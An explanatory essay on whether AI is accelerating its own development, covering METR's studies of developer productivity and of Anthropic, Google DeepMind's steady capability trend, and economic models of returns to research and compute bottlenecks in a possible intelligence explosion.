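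METR ran an experiment in early 2025, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

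The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"). Nate Rush, a METR researcher, told IBM that the study could not explain the gap, and that time is only one aspect of productivity.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers knew their projects unusually well, which left little for an AI to add, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. METR's February 2026 progress report presents newer data as evidence on how AI speeds up developers. The experiment becomes harder to repeat as AI improves. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to work without it, or may withhold the tasks where they would miss it most, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

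People's impressions of how much AI helps them can still differ from its actual effect. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. They estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 was around the time of the experiment in which AI made people slower. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the experiment. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found it plausible that the highest estimates were too high.

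Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below its staff's estimate of fourfold. The later estimate of twelvefold deserves at least as much doubt, because it came from interviews and informal polls on the company's internal chat, and people who have just received a much better tool are likely to notice what it does well. Even if the estimate were accurate, a twelvefold gain on the tasks people give to AI would not speed up the rest of their work.

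### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by starting from the models instead of the people who build them. It spent 11 weeks on the study and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

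The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of the company's spending on running agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic supplied most of what they asked for but in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

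METR is more cautious overall. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It also limits the claim to well-specified tasks. The index is a weaker guide to work that needs judgement, where models lag behind. A point on the index has no fixed practical value, so doubling the rate doesn't mean that each new model is twice as useful to a researcher.

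The index can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Anthropic may have spent more on training, though METR is confident that this does not explain the change, because training compute was not growing faster than before. Anthropic may also have happened to find a better way to train models. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four public measures and links the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Those models appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they can't simply explain a change a year later. But they show that a new method can speed up progress whether or not an AI helped to find it.

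Epoch AI saw no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had too little early data on this test to be sure of spotting a change. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions like these. A company that trains hard on the skills its index measures could therefore see the index rise faster without a matching gain elsewhere.

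METR thinks AI is likely responsible for a majority of the acceleration as of October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's contribution is therefore smaller than the headline suggests. If the rate went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at a rate of almost 1.5 without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.3 times as fast (2/1.5). If AI accounts for the whole increase, it makes the company twice as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, a rate of 1.3, AI would be making the company only about 1.13 times as fast if it again accounts for just over half of the increase. These figures leave out the help that people already got from AI during the baseline period.

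Anthropic staff told METR that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of the conclusions and says AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Outsiders can't reproduce the estimate from public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. A jump might come from one unusually large model and never recur, while a steeper slope should continue in the next models. The evidence for a steeper slope includes three models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's own estimate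 was about 1.7 before it added its recent internal models.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Similarly, in the 100-day project, AI did most of the coding and the pace hardly changed.

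About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% isn't comparable to the 26% of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, because the first is a share of code changes and the second is a share of research work, and people can take part in work that Claude leads. The need for human involvement also doesn't explain the lack of a speed-up. According to METR, Anthropic got faster mainly through AI that assists people, so a company whose staff steer nearly every code change could still move much faster than before.

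The difference between the two companies may be real. Anthropic may have had better coding agents or used them more, and Google DeepMind may be held back by something that AI doesn't yet help with. But the companies also use different indexes, and an acceleration might not show up on an index of older or easier tests. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to score both sets of models on the same internal index.

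The trend can also stay steady while AI's contribution grows. Suppose people working without AI would have raised the index by 10 points last year but only 8 this year, because they had already made the easy improvements. If AI added 2 points this year, the index would still rise by 10. AI would have prevented a slowdown, but the trend alone would not show this.

This might help to explain a remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published by The News International at the end of November, reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. If he meant that AI made progress faster, his remark is hard to reconcile with the October report. The two are easier to reconcile if he meant that AI contributed much of the progress that did occur, or if the effect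 had become clear only in the most recent models. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the measurements ended in October and these companies' figures have been changing within months.

### Commercial interest

Investors pay more for an AI company that seems to be accelerating and about to pull ahead. Anthropic commissioned METR's study, which came out shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic also supplied the data, and the two employees who worked most closely with METR collected much of it and did some of the analysis. METR also tests models for several large AI companies, which it says have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

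These are good reasons to discount the claims that outsiders can't check, especially estimates of staff productivity, but weaker reasons to dismiss the study. McCandlish says work on it began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. While the study was under way, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development strengthens the case for regulation, which a company interested only in its share price would probably not want. A cynic could answer that a call for everyone to slow down suits a company that is ahead.

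METR's past willingness to criticise Anthropic publicly matters more than anyone's stated motives. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up the work substantially before taking it over completely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

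In October, Google DeepMind reported no speed-up, although it had much the same commercial reason to announce one as other companies did. This counts against the idea that companies simply say what sells. Kavukcuoglu's later remark fits that idea better, since it came in an interview about how quickly the company was releasing new models.

### Secrecy

Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered its best evidence from a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let the company redact anything, but METR could still disclose what kinds of data it had seen, that there were redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they do. The public version therefore rests mainly on the capability index, and readers have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports the same conclusions. Much of the analysis of what might slow the acceleration is also missing, which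 makes it harder to judge how long the acceleration will last.

McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the redacted material would give away commercially sensitive details and help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that METR worries about. This argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method, but less convincing for a figure such as the share of the acceleration due to AI, which would do little to help a competitor achieve the same acceleration.

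METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the earlier risk report it criticised in May also relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had received some of that evidence through other joint work with Anthropic, so even its sceptical review depended on what the company was willing to share.

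Both companies that have published detailed figures say they want more openness. OpenAI has called for a legal duty on AI companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Regular access would help with a weakness of METR's study, which covered one company over one period. METR's researchers changed their view of the possible bottlenecks several times as new information arrived. But if evaluators can't publish what they see, everyone else will know no more than they do now. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators read the full report without giving it to the company's competitors.

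## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. That depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI can do more research, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work.

Progress in AI software can speed up even as improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. It takes two papers to make AI software twice as efficient, so one researcher needs two months. The same computer can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three, they need a month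 and a half, and progress is speeding up.

### The growth equation

Most published analyses use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of compute can achieve, R is research effort, and a is a constant.

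The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size improves software half as fast each time S doubles.

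While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last.

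### Doubling times for three values of r

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 6.9 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 9.1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 10th | 20.9 | 6 | 1.7 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

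6 / (1 − 0.871) ≈ 46 months

According to the equation, software becomes infinitely efficient in less than four years. No real computer can do an infinite amount of work, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

At r = 0.8, progress slows but never stops. It could still be very fast at first, because full automation would bring a sudden jump in research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models. The largest companies employ thousands of researchers. How much the jump would help depends on λ. A thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4.

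Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. This outcome is usually called "fizzling out", though it can include a year of very rapid progress.

If β is 1, the example with r = 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but most economists assume that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 0.6 and β to 0.5 also gives an r of 1.2, but each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after 90 months instead of 46. Progress speeds up in both cases because r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, but how sharply it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β.

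### Why the equation produces an infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the infinity comes partly from the equation's form. Because the growth rate depends on a power of S, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an alternative in which each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Growth is then faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

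The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to build and test each successor before using it. If each successor takes six months and has the square of its predecessor's ability, ability goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. After five years it would be a number with 309 digits, but still finite. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on in two years, then again in one year, then in six months. The speed becomes infinite after four years, but only because the example has no minimum time for making a chip.

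None of this makes very fast growth unlikely, since a 309-digit number is hardly more believable than infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and accepts that the standard equation could be accurate over a large range of capability before it fails. His argument does show that a minimum time per generation would eventually limit the pace, however good each new model is at research. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

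### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known evidence on how fast research gets harder comes from the wider economy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared American research effort with growth in productivity. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by about 5.2% a year and productivity by 1.4%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r, the number of times productivity doubles for each doubling of research effort, of about 0.27. Bloom's team reported a similar figure of 0.32. If r for AI software were that low, progress would slow sharply once AI research was fully automated.

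However, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that these data are weak evidence even about the United States. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. By the usual statistical standard, the data also can't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. It presumably had some effect, but the reason for thinking so has to come from elsewhere.

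### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They inferred its efficiency from its playing strength, using a rule for how many rating points a faster program gains, and measured research effort by the number of tests that volunteers ran each day. From 255 data points for efficiency, they estimated an r of 0.83.

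Data for the other fields were much thinner. For each one, the researchers had a single figure for average progress over a period of four to twenty-one years, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started with a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
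| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The chess range is calculated from the paper's standard error. Only the range for logic-puzzle solvers excludes 1. These programs check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and they have little in common with language models.

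The estimate depends on the method as well as the data. For Stockfish, simply dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate, which would change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion. The estimate also depends on what counts as research effort. A count of chess programmers leaves out people working on neural networks in general, yet Stockfish's biggest jump came in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions.

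Eth and Davidson start from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it by judgement. They raise it because it leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, and because new abilities matter as well as efficiency, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress may have depended on the rapid growth in compute at the time. In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ran many simulations with values of r above and below 1, and had r fall as software approached its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose for r and the model's other inputs.

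Chan and colleagues report newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. Chan and colleagues average the central values to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

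This calculation depends heavily on the high value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any research field. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and 44 months if λ is 0.5. A tenfold speed-up in 44 months would still matter a great deal, but governments would have more than two extra years to react.

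In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get a value of about 1 with a simpler method. They take algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including both compute and people, to have each tripled every year. They also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different values in the same calculation if research effort still triples.

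| Growth in efficiency per year | What it covers | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of development | 2.1 |

So experts who agreed completely about research effort could still disagree about whether progress would speed up.

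Most published values for r fall between about 0.5 and 2, but the estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. Eth and Davidson relied on work by Erdil and colleagues. So did *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, which sets r at 1.25. Ho worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues. *GATE*'s range for β spans roughly a factor of ten. If that range is centred on the model's default, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.

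### What the estimates leave out

Nearly all these figures measure how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level, but the argument about AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether r is similar for both. More efficient training might produce a more capable model instead of more copies, and it is unclear how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, in which case the usual estimates understate the effect of better models. Ord similarly points out that an equation in which S stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

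The estimates also come from a time when compute was growing rapidly. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. Part of what looks like better software may therefore have come from more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not hold for an AI workforce that grows a hundredfold within months or a few years. Chan and colleagues consider such growth possible after full automation. The American research workforce took about seventy years to grow that much.

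### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Thorstad

Philosophers debated compounding returns before anyone tried to estimate r for AI. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers examined an assumption that I. J. Good had taken for granted and that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on. Chalmers calls it a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more capable than its designers can design one that is 10% more capable again, and this continues, the 25th generation is almost eleven times as capable as the original designers.

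Chalmers considered the objection that returns might diminish, so that a 10% better designer produces only a 5% better design. He replied that small differences in ability often have large effects. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, but Turing helped to invent the computer. This is a reason to expect big gains from a somewhat better researcher when big discoveries are available. It is a weaker reason to expect them from later improvements to a mature technology, because even someone as able as Turing might find much less left to invent.

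Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the question as one of investment, where the return is how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but people build cities and spacecraft. The step from Homo erectus, an early human species, to modern humans also did not take ten times as long as the step from the more ape-like Australopithecus to Homo erectus. Further improvements apparently did not become much harder for natural selection to make as brains got better. Yudkowsky also argues that the history of science is a poor guide to self-improving AI. Scientists' brains stayed much the same throughout, so that history shows what happens when more people work on a problem, but not when the researchers themselves become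 more intelligent.

This last point applies to all the estimates of r above, which come from human researchers. The evidence from evolution is harder to use. Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from language and knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, so it is unclear how much of it is due to better brains. Evolution also provides only one example, and no measure of "improvement" that could go into an equation.

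In the 2022 working paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion that continued until machines far surpassed people would be so unusual that believing in it requires strong evidence, which its supporters have not supplied. Research normally gets harder over time. Bloom's team found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that even exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

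The chip example is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it seems. Chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so r was around 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, though they think both may be somewhat too high. Ideas about chips were getting much harder to find, but the same returns in AI software would still produce an explosion. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, which people who expect an explosion already accept.

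Whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Erdil and colleagues use a rule for Stockfish in which each doubling of the program's efficiency adds about 99 rating points, however good the program already is. Linear gains in rating points therefore correspond to exponential gains in efficiency. Neither scale measures how much additional research a better system does, which we need to know to tell whether self-improvement accelerates. The dependence on scale answers part of Thorstad's objection, but it also makes Chalmers's argument harder to state, because "10% more intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed scale.

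Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. A sustained explosion requires r to stay above 1 for many doublings, and the available data can't establish that it is above 1 now. But predicting a slowdown also requires knowing r. An explosion also doesn't have to last long to be dangerous. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the physical limits lie just above human ability.

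### The strength of the loop in 2026

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies only after full automation, when research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. While people still do part of the work, it rises more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition:

return to research × rise in research effort for each 1% rise in software efficiency > 1

where the rise in effort is also in per cent. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would speed up even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips.

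They estimate the second factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used in its study of Anthropic. If the return to research is 1, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to be self-sustaining, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

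To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that the first did not help researchers at all and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The 9% figure is well below 15%, and it is probably too high, since staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

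But the average over those 16 points could hide a recent increase. AI gave researchers almost no help in early 2025, so much of the gain probably came from the last few points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If the return is 1.5 instead of 1, each point has to add only about 10%, which is just above the estimate of 9%. If the return is 0.8, the threshold rises to 19%.

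The loop could also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. AI might speed up progress on only some parts of the software, such as the routines that chips run during training. Suppose two parts each account for half of the compute used in training. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, but making it infinitely efficient cuts it by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and consider it likely. They also think AI's progress may accelerate first, and possibly only, on tasks with clear scores, while its other abilities improve more slowly.

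### Why a small error in r matters so much

Even if the growth equation is right, recursive self-improvement is hard to predict because the forecast depends on whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. The next table uses the earlier example, with β at 1 and a first doubling of six months, to show how many times as efficient the software becomes.

| Time since full automation | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
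|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| 3 years 4 months | 31 | 102 | about 20,000 |

The three values of r span a narrower range than any of the ranges estimated for AI research, and even the Stockfish data, the best available, are too imprecise to distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 1. In most forecasts, errors grow in proportion to the error in the inputs, but here they compound because a slightly faster doubling makes the next one faster too.

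The slowest and fastest cases are hard to tell apart after a year, because they differ by only about 20% at that point, and published measurements of efficiency growth differ from each other by much more than that. The difference becomes obvious in the second or third year, but by then a company with an r of 1.2 would already have software far beyond anything its safety tests were designed for.

Even a precise measurement of r today would not be enough to predict the course of progress, because r can change. It must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how soon. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.05 with each doubling. The doubling time then shrinks from six months to a little over four, and by the tenth doubling it is back at six. The software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient, but this takes four years, and progress is never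 more than about 1.4 times as fast as at the start. If r had stayed at 1.2, the same equation would have reached infinity a few months before the end of those four years.

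## How compute, hardware and remaining human work limit the speed

In the growth equation, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort once AI does the research. This holds only if AI does all the work and research requires only thinking. If people still do a few of the tasks, they can delay the rest, and experiments also need compute, which adding researchers does not provide.

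### Work that people still do

Suppose AI does 90% of the work of building a new model instantly, and people do the other 10% at their usual pace. A job that took 100 days now takes ten, so the company works ten times as fast. Better AI cannot raise this any further unless it takes over some of the remaining work. In general,

maximum speed-up = 1 / share of the work that AI cannot do

The work that humans still do limits how much AI can speed up the whole process, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The limit is twofold if AI does half of the work and a hundredfold if it does 99%, so the last few tasks affect the speed far out of proportion to their share of the work.

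A January 2026 report from the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, says that the productivity boost could reach tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold as AI does a larger fraction of the work, and that the faster pace would soon overcome the remaining bottlenecks, according to Hindustan Times. These multiples are the maximum speedups when AI does 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the work and the rest takes as long as before. But faster AI research would only overcome the bottlenecks that better AI can remove.

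Some tasks are hard to automate because they depend on other people or on physical things, such as negotiating for data, meeting investors and officials, and maintaining and expanding data centres. Others, such as choosing a research question, lack a quick check that could be used to train an AI to do them well. Code review also limits speed where people cannot keep up with the code AI writes, as at Anthropic. A company could remove this limit at once by letting AI approve the changes, but it would lose a safeguard. Predictions about which tasks will be hard to automate have also been unreliable. Designing algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until AlphaEvolve began doing it in 2025.

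The tenfold limit assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of human work. In practice, more of one kind of work can often make up for less of another. If people don't have time to pick the three most promising ideas, AI could try thirty. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is 0 if research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and higher if one kind of work can more easily replace another. For values of σ below 1, the limit becomes

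maximum speed-up = (1 / share of the work that AI cannot do)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0, this gives the same tenfold limit as before. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold, though reaching it would take an unlimited amount of AI labour. The 0.61 comes from the economic model *GATE*, not from measurements of AI research.

Tadepalli also estimates how fast the human share of the work is shrinking, by treating a task's length as its difficulty and using METR's time horizon to work out which tasks AI can do. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people still did 10% of the work, two doublings would reduce that to 1.6%. In simulations with a wide range of inputs, remaining human work was the tighter limit in only about a fifth of cases, and in the rest it was how quickly AI labour became cheaper to run.

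This is encouraging for people who expect an intelligence explosion, but METR's tasks are a poor sample of the work that is hardest to automate. Negotiating for data, for example, is difficult for reasons other than the time it takes. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which may be the more serious limit.

### How labour and compute combine

In the earlier project of 100 days, the team spent half of its time waiting for experiments. An AI that did everything else instantly would therefore only double the pace, unless it also found a way to manage with fewer or smaller experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function. The usual one, with equal weights for labour and compute, is

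Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, including AI labour. All three start at 1. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and compute. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

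If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

A hundredfold rise in research labour on the same compute then gives

Y = 2 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.98

So a hundred times as many researchers get slightly less than twice as much done, and no number of researchers could more than double the output. The next table shows how the result changes with σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
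|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on output however much labour is added. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling, but it still grows by a smaller percentage than labour does.

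For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, so that labour grew 900-fold while compute kept growing as usual. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. In the formula above, those guesses correspond to elasticities of 0.5 and about 0.93. The five were not a representative sample, since the interviewers already knew them, but even their highest guess is far below the 900-fold increase in labour.

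### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how far companies shifted their spending from people to compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

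The first specification uses the production function unchanged, with K as the amount of compute. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages, giving an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If this estimate is right, companies could easily replace compute with labour, and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

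The second specification replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they need raw compute, they were buying more as its price fell. If they need full-size experiments, they kept buying them even though the price was rising faster than pay, which suggests that people could not replace them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

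Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. They have better data for the first, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

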